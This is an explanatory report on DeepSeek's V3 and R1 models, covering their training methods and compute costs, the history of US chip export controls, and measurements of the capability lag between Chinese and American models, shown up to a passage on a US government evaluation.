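# DeepSeek R1 and its effect on US chip export controls and the US–China AI race debate

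## What did DeepSeek release, and which US chip rules were in force?

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that develops large language models, the artificial intelligence (AI) systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. On 20 January 2025 it released a model called R1, which roughly matched o1, then the leading model of its type from the American company OpenAI. The US government had restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and some observers had expected Chinese companies to be far behind by then. Eight days after the release, Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means*, listed the questions commentators were asking: whether the chip restrictions had failed, whether large amounts of computing power still mattered, whether DeepSeek was a propaganda outlet, and whether the American lead was gone. These questions are hard to answer without knowing what DeepSeek made, which chips it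 used, and which chip sales the US had stopped by then.

### The company and its models

Liang Wenfeng co-founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm, in 2015, and started DeepSeek as a spin-off in May 2023. DeepSeek was obscure in the West, but it did not start out short of chips. Algorithmic trading firms often run their own data centres. By mid-2022 High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips and spent about $180 million on two data centres, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Only four other companies in China, all large technology firms, owned that many.

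DeepSeek released its V2 model in May 2024, V3 in December 2024, and R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of President Trump's second inauguration. On 27 January, DeepSeek's app ranked above ChatGPT in Apple's US download chart, and Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, lost more than $600 billion in market value.

DeepSeek built R1 from V3, which is a different kind of model. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. This process sets the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine its output. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, because it sends each token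 to a few specialised sub-networks. This greatly reduces the amount of computation. Pretraining took 2.66 million chip-hours, or about 54 days on that cluster, and accounted for about 96 percent of the chip-hours behind the widely quoted training cost of under $6 million. On DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models of 2024.

A reasoning model goes through a further stage. Developers take a pretrained model and train it by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward, to work through a problem in written steps before it answers. OpenAI showed the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024 and kept the method to itself. DeepSeek published its own. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues described first an experimental version, R1-Zero, which they made from the pretrained V3 without showing it any human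 examples of reasoning. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. A program checked each one, by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or by running code against tests, and gave a reward for correctness plus one for laying out the answer in the required format. The training then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

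If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes text like the right answers more probable and text like the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question, so the starting model must already succeed some of the time, as V3 did. Over the training, the share of problems solved at the first attempt on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The written reasoning also grew longer and began to include checks and second tries that nobody had programmed.

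R1-Zero's answers were hard to read, though, and mixed Chinese and English. To make R1, the team went back to the pretrained V3 and trained it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. It then ran reinforcement learning, trained the model on selected answers and ordinary writing tasks, and ran reinforcement learning again with rewards for helpfulness and safety. The extra stages barely changed the mathematics score, which ended at 79.8 percent, but they raised the score on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, from 53.6 for R1-Zero to 92.3 for R1.

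DeepSeek also used outputs from an early R1-series model to improve V3's reasoning in the final stage of V3's training. The company therefore had a working reasoning model before it released V3 in December, earlier than the release dates suggest.

DeepSeek released both models with open weights, so anyone can download the parameters, run the models on their own machines and modify them. OpenAI offered o1 only as a service. Other developers can build on published weights immediately, and the company cannot take them back. DeepSeek also released smaller versions of R1 that run on a good laptop. It did not release the training data.

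### Why chips, and what the controls are for

Training and running such models takes computing power, or compute, which is measured in chips, chip-hours or arithmetic operations. A chip's processing speed is the number of operations it performs per second. Its memory bandwidth is how fast it can read stored numbers, including the model's parameters. Its interconnect speed is how fast it exchanges data with other chips, which matters because a large training run spreads one calculation over thousands of them. Processing speed usually limits training, while memory bandwidth usually limits running a finished model, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025). Reasoning models shift some of the demand from processing speed to memory bandwidth because they write at length before every answer.

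Developing a model also takes compute for experiments that fail. *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary from the American policy institute RAND, compares the process to chemistry, where a team tries many mixtures before it has a formula. By RAND's figures, better methods have halved the compute needed for a given result roughly every eight months over the past twelve years. But a company with more chips can use the same methods and get better results. This is the basic argument for US export controls, which ban the sale of certain chips and chipmaking tools abroad or require a licence for it.

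The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces these rules, has given mostly military reasons for them. When it announced the first big package, in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), it cited weapons design, military decision-making and surveillance. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022), BIS officials also tied the package, in a briefing that week, to national security adviser Jake Sullivan's wish to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. By December 2024, BIS was naming two main objectives: slowing China's development of advanced AI and holding back its domestic chip industry.

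These aims are matters of degree. None of them requires stopping every Chinese company from ever matching a given American model, and Ball thought the controls were never likely to do that. He saw their purpose as denying China the computing base to serve AI to millions or billions of users. Judging the controls by a single model's test scores applies a stricter standard than their designers set, although Sullivan's phrase does give people a reason to measure the lead.

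### The rules up to January 2025

The restrictions began with notices to individual chip companies. On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the A100, and the upcoming H100, to China. *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* (Shacknews, 2022) quotes the filing. The government restricted AI chip sales by AMD, a rival US chip designer, at about the same time, as McGregor reported in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales* (2022). The general rule came on 7 October 2022, and its chip provisions took effect two weeks later. It covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which stayed legal because they had slower interconnects.

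BIS closed that gap on 17 October 2023. In *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), it dropped the interconnect test, kept the limit on processing power and added one on performance density, or processing power relative to chip size. The density limit was meant to stop buyers from evading the rule by combining many small chips, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023). The new rule also covered foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. BIS had planned to apply the limits from mid-November, but Nvidia disclosed on 24 October that the government had applied them to its chips immediately, Fortune (2023) reported. Nvidia then designed the H20, which SemiAnalysis described as right at the edge of the new limits. By February 2024, Nvidia was shipping substitutes to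 China that needed no licence, and the government had not granted it any licences for the restricted chips, according to Fortune (2024).

| Chip | What it is good at | Sale to China without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Training and running models; the leading AI chip until the H100 | Legal until 26 August 2022 |
| H100 | Training and running the largest models | Never legal |
| H800 | Training: about the H100's processing speed, with a slower interconnect | Legal from its launch, after the October 2022 rule, until October 2023 |
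| H20 | Running models: high memory bandwidth, but about 15 percent of the H100's processing speed | Legal from its launch, after the October 2023 rule, until 9 April 2025 |

The H100, H800 and H20 all belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation of 2022. Based on the end date given in Nvidia (2025), the H20 was still on open sale to Chinese buyers when R1 appeared.

The US issued three more rules in the seven weeks before R1. On 2 December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, along with 24 types of chipmaking equipment. It also added 140 entities, including Chinese chip factories and toolmakers, to its list of restricted buyers (*Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors*, 2024). RAND pointed out that this left a gap, because China could still buy H20 chips containing the memory it could no longer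 freely buy by itself.

The widest of the three was the diffusion framework of 13 January 2025, set out in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). It extended chip licensing to many other countries and gave many of them an allocation, partly to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. It also restricted the export of model weights for the first time, but only for closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, not for open-weight models. A rule issued two days later, described in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025), required foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, to verify that their advanced chips were not going to restricted Chinese buyers. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC had already made at least hundreds of thousands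 of restricted AI chip dies for the Chinese company Huawei.

Neither January rule had taken practical effect when R1 came out. Companies had until 31 January to comply with the foundry rule, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025), and BIS gave them 120 days from publication for most of the diffusion framework. The December rule was in force, but it covered memory and chipmaking tools, and DeepSeek already had its chips. V3 and R1 were therefore a test of the 2022 and 2023 rules, but only a partial one, because those rules restrict sales and not use. A100s bought before August 2022 and H800s bought before October 2023 kept running in Chinese data centres after the bans.

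### Shift or reinterpretation

In January 2025, people tended to conflate the measured capabilities of Chinese models, expert beliefs about the gap between US and Chinese models, discussion by the press and politicians, and government action. DeepSeek might have changed any of these without changing the others. A change counts as a shift if the underlying trend broke, and as a reinterpretation if the trend continued but people understood it differently.

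If Chinese labs had been catching up steadily for two years while few people in Washington were watching, policymakers there would have been right to revise their view of Chinese progress after R1, even though nothing unusual had happened in the labs.

A useful measure of a shift in capability is the lag, meaning the number of months between the release of an American model and that of the first Chinese model to match it. If a shift occurred, the lag would become clearly shorter than the earlier trend implied and stay short over several later releases. One close match is weak evidence, since models come out at irregular intervals and a lab may do well on mathematics and less well elsewhere. If the lag after January 2025 stayed within its earlier range, there was no shift in capability.

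CSIS argued early on that DeepSeek's performance and cost continued long-standing trends, and that the only surprise was that a Chinese lab had achieved them. But the lead can change suddenly even when the field as a whole progresses steadily, so those trends do not settle much about the US–China race.

Measuring expert opinion requires dated estimates, ideally numbers from the same people before and after R1. Later claims that nothing was surprising are weak evidence because they are easy to make. Where an expert did revise an estimate, the time it took helps to show whether circumstances had changed or the old estimate had been wrong. Public talk is easier to observe, in headlines, speeches and share prices, but it is the poorest guide to the other three. For example, the markets fell about a month after V3 became public, although V3 already contained most of the costly training behind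 R1.

A policy that came after DeepSeek's release was not necessarily caused by it. If BIS had published the diffusion framework two weeks later, many people would have called it a response to DeepSeek. Better evidence would be officials citing DeepSeek as their reason, a draft that changed after January 2025, or a measure that nobody had been asking for beforehand. The H20 licence requirement is harder to judge than the January rules. RAND called for restrictions on the chip on 5 February 2025, with DeepSeek as its main example, and the requirement came nine weeks later. But RAND's argument rested partly on a gap in the December memory rule, which predated the release of both V3 and R1.

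## What did V3 and R1 cost, and was the cost a surprise?

The figure of about $6 million in January 2025 headlines came from a table in DeepSeek's report on V3. It covers only the rental price of the chips for the final training run. Much of the argument that followed arose because people compared it with figures that measure other things, such as the yearly budgets of American AI companies.

### The V3 run

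DeepSeek split the run into three stages in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*:

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 an hour is an assumed rental price, and DeepSeek did not disclose what it paid for its chips. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used a range of $1.50 to $3 an hour for other Chinese companies' training runs. At those prices, V3's training would have cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

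The chip-hours are easier to check than the price. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to correct it. For V3's pretraining, that gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

In January 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, checked whether DeepSeek's chips could have done the pretraining in the reported time. The pretraining hours come to 9.6 billion chip-seconds, so each chip must have averaged about 340 trillion useful operations per second. That is 23 percent of the top speed Epoch assumed for an H800, an unremarkable share. Epoch found no sign that DeepSeek had underreported its costs, and thought it was more puzzling that the run had taken so many hours.

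Four months later, DeepSeek's engineers published figures that allow a more precise check. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives 250 billion operations per token. This is slightly more than the rule of thumb's 6 × 37 billion, which leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another. Multiplying by 14.8 trillion tokens and dividing by the chip-seconds gives 386 trillion operations per second per chip, close to the 385 trillion the engineers measured on the cluster. They also measured 273 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, as DeepSeek had reported.

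All these inputs come from DeepSeek, so the agreement shows only that its account is consistent. Outsiders can check the parameter count because the weights are public, but they can't check the number of training tokens, and twice as many tokens would have meant twice the cost. However, Epoch considered 14.8 trillion tokens normal for a model of this size. A large understatement would mean that DeepSeek used an unusually large training set and had some reason to hide it, and nobody has produced evidence of such a training set.

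### How DeepSeek did it on slower chips

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest open-weight American model of 2024, took 30.8 million chip-hours to train, according to AI researcher Nathan Lambert's Interconnects essay *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*. That is more than 11 times V3's total, and V3 got better results. V3 needed fewer chip-hours mostly because it does less arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues count 2,448 billion operations per token for Llama, almost ten times as many as for V3.

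V3 needs so few because it uses a mixture of experts, a design in which only some of the model's specialised sub-networks, or experts, run for each token. Each of 58 layers has one shared expert that processes every token and 256 others, which are scored for each token so that only the eight with the highest scores run. Without correction, such a system tends to send most tokens to a few experts, which overloads some chips while others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, but a penalty strong enough to work also makes the model worse. DeepSeek mostly avoided this by adding an adjustable number to each expert's score. After every training step, the software lowered the number for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones. The number affects which experts run but not how much weight their output carries.

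Spreading the experts over many chips creates heavy traffic between the chips, so the H800's slower interconnect was a disadvantage. Nvidia had cut the speed of the links between chips in the same server from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second, which left about 160 usable in each direction. The links between servers carried only about 50. DeepSeek placed each layer's experts on 64 chips in eight servers. Epoch AI estimated that if all traffic had used the links between servers, sending the tokens to their experts would have taken 11 days. With the return trips and the backward pass, which computes corrections to the model, communication alone could have taken longer than the whole training run did.

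DeepSeek dealt with this in two main ways. It limited each token to experts in at most four servers, sent one copy of the token to each server over the slow link, and passed it on over the faster links inside the server. It also wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that feeds data through the model from both ends at once, so that a chip can calculate on one batch while it exchanges data for another. But up to 20 of each chip's processing units handled traffic instead of training the model.

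DeepSeek did most of the multiplication with 8-bit numbers, where developers normally use 16-bit ones. That halves the memory each number takes up and in theory doubles the chip's speed. But 8 bits cover a narrow range, so if one scale has to fit a few extreme values, the ordinary values lose precision. DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale, using groups of 128 for the data passing through the model and blocks of 128 by 128 for the parameters. Its engineers found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up 8-bit products, which caused errors of up to 2 percent in long sums. Their software moved the running total to more precise circuits after every 128 terms. In trials, the model's prediction error stayed within 0.25 percent of a 16-bit version's. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis,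 reports that leading American labs had trained in 8 bits for some time. But nobody had released an open model of this size trained that way.

The other well-known technique, multi-head latent attention, mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run. A language model stores some numbers about every earlier token to avoid recomputing them, and it must read them all each time it writes a new token. DeepSeek compresses these numbers before storing them. V3 needs 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. For an answer of 32,768 tokens, the limit during most of R1-Zero's training, that comes to 2.3 gigabytes instead of 17. The saving matters a great deal for a reasoning model, which has to write millions of long answers during training.

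DeepSeek had already used mixture of experts and latent attention in V2, released in May 2024. Anyone who read the V2 paper could have expected much of V3's efficiency.

### What R1 added

DeepSeek gave no cost for R1 in January 2025, so Epoch AI tried to work one out for the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero:

training steps × answers per step × tokens per answer × 37 billion parameters × 8 operations

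Four of the eight operations are for writing each token and four are for learning from it. Writing takes four because V3's type of attention needs extra arithmetic. Epoch read the number of steps (about 8,000) and the average answer length (about 4,000 tokens) from DeepSeek's charts. The paper did not give the number of answers per step, so Epoch used 65,536, the figure from an earlier DeepSeek project, and called this its biggest uncertainty. The result was 6 × 10^23 operations, which would cost about $1 million if the chips ran as efficiently as in pretraining. R1's later stages might have doubled that and fewer answers per step might have halved it, so Epoch kept $1 million as its estimate for the whole of R1.

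The actual numbers came out in September 2025, when the journal *Nature* published a revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek had used 512 H800s for 198 hours to train R1-Zero and for another 80 hours to train R1, plus 5,000 chip-hours to produce training examples:

(512 × 198) + (512 × 80) + 5,000 ≈ 147,000 chip-hours

At $2 an hour, that comes to $294,000. A Reuters story carried by CTV News gave this total but mentioned only the 80 hours, which account for $82,000 of it.

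Epoch's estimate was therefore about 3.4 times too high, which is respectable for an outside guess, though luck helped because two large errors partly cancelled out. The real batch was 512 answers per step, 128 times smaller than Epoch had assumed. With that batch size and the actual 10,400 steps, Epoch's formula gives a hundredth of the operations it had estimated. Yet R1-Zero took about a fifth of the chip time Epoch had expected. The answers were probably longer on average than 4,000 tokens, and the chips must have run far less efficiently than in pretraining, since writing text one token at a time leaves much of a chip idle.

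R1 cost much less than V3 by either figure. Together the two models cost about $5.9 million in chip time, and R1 accounted for 5 percent of that. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* likewise reported the $294,000 as an addition to roughly $6 million for the base model. Scoring each answer against others to the same question helped keep R1's cost down, because a common alternative trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the rewards.

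The disclosure also weakens a suspicion Patel and colleagues raised in January, that DeepSeek had left R1's compute out of the paper because publishing the figure would have revealed more chips than it wanted to admit to. The final runs used 512 chips for less than 12 days. The $294,000 excludes earlier experiments, though, including trials of a 30-billion-parameter model on DeepSeek's A100s.

### The cost of a run and the cost of a company

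DeepSeek said in the V3 report that its $5.576 million figure excluded earlier research and test runs. In one of those tests, DeepSeek checked its 8-bit method by training a model about the size of V2 on roughly a trillion tokens. At the 155 billion operations per token that Zhao and colleagues gave for V2, that run used about 4 percent as much compute as V3's entire training. If the 16-bit version used for comparison ran equally long, the full test used about 8 percent.

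Lambert guessed in Interconnects that pretraining experiments for V3 used two to four times the compute of the final run, which would add $11 million to $22 million. His own team at Ai2, a nonprofit lab, fine-tuned about 1,000 models to settle the recipe for a single release. DeepSeek reported only 5,000 chip-hours for V3's last training stage, but that stage used outputs from an early R1-series model, and the table leaves out that model's training. If DeepSeek also trained on outputs from American models, which it has denied doing for R1's reasoning examples, the cost of developing those models is missing too.

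Better evidence on how much companies spend on experiments came in 2026, when two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their accounts to sell shares in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu compared each company's spending on research compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs for its released models. Final runs made up 22.6 percent of the total at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. At OpenAI in 2024, they made up 9.6 percent of a much larger total, $5 billion. If DeepSeek's share fell in the same range, the $5.9 million for V3 and R1 would imply total research compute spending of $26 million to $61 million. This estimate is rough because it is based on only three companies, and the figures for each have wide margins of error.

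The $6 million training figure excludes salaries and hardware. DeepSeek listed 139 technical authors on the V3 report, and Interconnects estimated that running the whole company cost around $500 million a year, while acknowledging limited knowledge of business costs in China. Investors were alarmed by a comparison between the cost of one training run and the billions that American companies spend across their whole operations. A like-for-like comparison gives a much smaller gap, but its size depends on how many chips DeepSeek had.

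### How many chips DeepSeek had

The best-known estimate comes from Patel and colleagues, who wrote on 31 January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. The rest would have been H20s, and DeepSeek had many more of those on order. They estimated that its servers cost about $1.6 billion in total, plus $944 million to operate. DeepSeek kept the chips at several sites and shared them with High-Flyer, which also used them for trading.

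None of this contradicts the $5.576 million figure. A company with 10,000 H800s has 88 million chip-hours a year, and V3's final run would have used about 3 percent of them. But SemiAnalysis gave no source for its chip count. The key sentences begin with "We believe", and the details are in a product for paying customers. The dollar figures don't confirm the count, because they follow from it. At $1.6 billion for 50,000 chips, each chip comes to $32,000, close to the market price of an H100 at the time.

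Most later claims depend on earlier ones. In April 2025 the US House Select Committee on China published an investigation of DeepSeek. One of its announcements put the number of Nvidia chips at over 60,000, but with the word "reportedly". Another described the investigation as highlighting existing reporting of tens of thousands of chips (House Select Committee on China, 2025). The committee later obtained internal Nvidia records, and according to NTD's *Nvidia Helped Chinese DeepSeek AI Firm Now Linked to Military*, its chairman quoted a statement in them that V3 needed only 2.788 million H800 hours. The quoted words match a sentence in the summary of DeepSeek's own report, so Nvidia's staff had probably copied them rather than confirming the figure independently.

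A remark by DeepSeek's engineers suggests a smaller stock of chips. Zhao and colleagues wrote that the network they built for V3 could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" had kept it to just over 2,000. A company with 20,000 H800s and H100s in one place would surely have connected more of them. But the remark covers only one network, so DeepSeek could have had other chips elsewhere, as SemiAnalysis described. Accounts of the H100s also conflict. US officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had access to large volumes of them, and Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

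The well-documented chip holdings are High-Flyer's 10,000 or more A100s and the 2,048 H800s that trained V3. A total in the low tens of thousands is easy to believe. The figure of 50,000 Hopper chips may be right, but the only evidence for it is one firm's claim.

### Was V3 cheaper than the trend?

Even a true figure of $5.576 million would be unremarkable if everyone's costs were falling that fast. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, argued nine days after R1's release that they were. Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, and his argument has three steps:

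1. The cost of training a model of a given quality falls about 4-fold a year, so a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o should cost about a quarter as much a year later.
2. V3 was somewhat worse than those models, by an amount worth about a 2-fold difference in training cost.
3. An ordinary company following the trend would therefore have made V3 for about an eighth of what the American models had cost.

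Amodei added that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If it cost less than $45 million, which is eight times V3's cost, V3 was no cheaper than the trend predicted. Amodei thought V3 was probably not even on the trend.

All of these inputs are rough. Amodei introduced the 4-fold rate with "I'd guess" and the 2-fold gap with "let's say", and he declined to give Sonnet's exact cost. He was also writing about a competitor in an essay defending export controls, so he had reasons to make DeepSeek look ordinary. But he knew what Sonnet had cost, and hardly anyone else writing about DeepSeek did.

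The guesses matter less if one can see how much the answer moves with them. The table shows how expensive the American model must have been for V3 to count as cheaper than the trend, under different assumptions:

| Yearly fall in cost | If V3 was as good as the American model | If V3 was 2-fold behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | over $9 million | over $19 million |
| 2.8-fold | over $16 million | over $32 million |
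| 4-fold | over $22 million | over $45 million |

The lowest rate comes from a 2020 paper by Amodei's team, and he thought progress had sped up a good deal since then. The middle rate corresponds to RAND's figure of a halving every eight months. Patel and colleagues also gave a rate of 4-fold a year, but they attributed it only to unnamed "estimates", so it adds little support. These rates measure compute, not dollars, and cheaper hardware would make costs fall somewhat faster.

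If Sonnet cost $30 million, Amodei's inputs make V3 more expensive than the trend predicted, while the 2.8-fold rate puts it almost exactly on the trend. If V3 was also as good as Sonnet, as DeepSeek's own tests suggested, it cost about half what the 2.8-fold rate predicted. So independent estimates support a weaker version of Amodei's claim: V3's cost was probably within about a factor of two of the trend, and may have been below it. They do not support the idea that DeepSeek suddenly made training ten or a hundred times cheaper.

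Llama 3.1 405B does not fit this argument well. Meta released it in July 2024, five months before V3. If costs fall 4-fold a year, they should have fallen 1.8-fold in that time, but V3 took less than a tenth of the chip-hours and was the better model. This is partly because Meta chose a design that uses every parameter for every token. American companies with closed models may well have been much more efficient than Meta, and Epoch AI guessed that DeepSeek was still about six months behind the best of them. But those companies did not publish their costs, so people who had only public figures had good reason to be surprised by V3.

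The other common comparison used an outdated figure. Reuters compared R1's cost with a 2023 remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that training a foundation model had cost much more than $100 million. At Amodei's rate of cost decline, a $100 million run from early 2023 would have cost about $9 million by the end of 2024.

Many people also took R1's low price as proof of a low cost. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Epoch AI attributed most of this 27-fold difference to OpenAI's profit margin, and Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek was selling at cost to win customers. They also pointed out that Google had released a reasoning model a month before R1, at an even lower price and with far less publicity.

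R1's cost needs a different explanation, because reasoning training was too new to have a trend. Amodei argued that companies were still spending so little on it that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, so any company with a strong pretrained model could catch up quickly. The $294,000 that DeepSeek disclosed eight months later fits his argument well. He expected quick catch-up to end as companies raised their spending on reasoning training to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Patel and colleagues similarly predicted that future matches would take longer than the roughly four months DeepSeek needed to match o1 after OpenAI first showed it.

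## Did China's measured lag change after R1?

Almost two years of releases can now be used to check the prediction that later Chinese models would take longer than R1 did to match American ones. In Epoch AI's index, R1 arrived about four months after the American model it matched. Most leading Chinese models since have trailed by four to eight months. The lag therefore did not fall after R1, although some other measures put the gap at a few percent or a few weeks.

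### From test scores to months

A single benchmark can't track a lag for long, because scores approach the maximum as models improve. Claude 3 Opus, one of the best models of March 2024, correctly answered about half the questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems. By spring 2026, OpenAI's best model scored 96 percent and DeepSeek's scored 90 percent, which leaves little room to measure a gap.

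The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by putting many benchmarks on one scale, including benchmarks that some of the models never took. It uses item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. In the version described by scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, an essay by a pseudonymous blogger, each model has one capability number and each benchmark has two numbers, a difficulty and a slope:

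expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope measures how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar strength. Software searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the observed scores. On the resulting scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 130 and GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, has 150.

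Epoch AI measures the lag by comparing models that were the best from their own country when they came out. For the best Chinese model at any date, it finds the most recent leading American model with the same or a lower score and counts the time since that American model's release. Scores within one point count as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months, ranging from four to 14, and every model at the frontier was American. The comparison effectively begins in May 2024 because no Chinese model matched GPT-4 before then.

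### Where R1 falls in the series

Epoch AI published the underlying scores, so the lag can be calculated for individual models. The table lists leading American models in order of release, with the first Chinese model to match each one.

| American model | Released | Score | First Chinese model to match it | Score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | DeepSeek V2, May 2024 | 125.5 | 14 months |
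| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, September 2024 | 129.3 | 3 months |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.4 | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 139.3 | 4.3 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | Updated R1, May 2025 | 141.8 | 5.7 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.0 | Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking, July 2025 | 145.3 | 4.0 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 | None by the end of 2025 | – | Over 8 months |

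R1 beat o1-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released alongside the preview of o1, but fell three points short of the full o1. R1's lag of 4.3 months rounds to Epoch's minimum. Qwen3 Thinking had a slightly shorter lag six months later, so R1 doesn't stand out even among the models with the shortest lags.

The three-month figure for Qwen2.5 is below Epoch's official minimum because the table above leaves out Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The index gives all versions of that model a single score of 132.3, but an older Epoch AI table scored the May 2024 version at 126.2 and the September version at 132.2. The single score makes the American frontier look too high in the spring and summer of 2024, which lengthens the lag for Chinese models released that year.

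V3 has the same problem. The newer index gives a single score, 136.5, to both the original December 2024 release and the March 2025 update. That score would put the original level with o1-mini only three and a half months after o1-mini's release, and ahead of R1. The older table scores the original at 132.3, between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, which makes its lag about six months. The older figure better reflects what DeepSeek had in December.

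The lags in the table show no shift in capability at R1. The large drop in the lag came earlier, between May and September 2024. After R1 the lag rose to almost six months, fell to four, and then rose past eight. The top Chinese score barely changed for the rest of 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max in September, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November and DeepSeek's V3.2 in December all scored between 144.6 and 145.3. Over the same months the top American score rose to 154.0, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. By the end of December the best Chinese model matched a level American models had reached nine months earlier.

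The error ranges for R1 (136.9 to 141.2) and o1 (140.0 to 143.9) overlap, so R1 may have equalled o1, in which case its lag would be only six weeks. There are also just three matches before R1, counting V3, which is too few to establish a firm earlier trend. An improvement of a month or so at R1 could easily go undetected in these data, but a lasting fall in the lag to one or two months would show in the next three rows.

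A second set of scores also suggests that China did not start catching up faster after R1. *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, by the blogger tomwong001, describes a chart of US government test results on which R1 sits at about 150 points and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, from April 2026, at about 800. The American and Chinese lines rise at roughly the same rate, six to nine months apart, whereas a faster catch-up would have made the Chinese line steeper.

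### The US government's tests

Those results come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department. Its method is a simpler relative of Epoch's. It treats every individual task as an exam question and drops the slope:

probability that a model solves a task = σ(θ − δ)

θ (theta) is the model's capability and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The odds of success, meaning the chance of solving a task divided by the chance of failing it, then equal e^(θ − δ). If one model's θ is higher than another's by a given amount, its odds are higher by the same factor on every task. CAISI stretches the scale so that 400 points mean tenfold odds. It weights each field of testing equally, whatever the number of benchmarks in it.

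CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. It compared R1, R1's May update and the newer V3.1 with four American models, including GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. CAISI found that the best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark and solved over 20 percent more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity.

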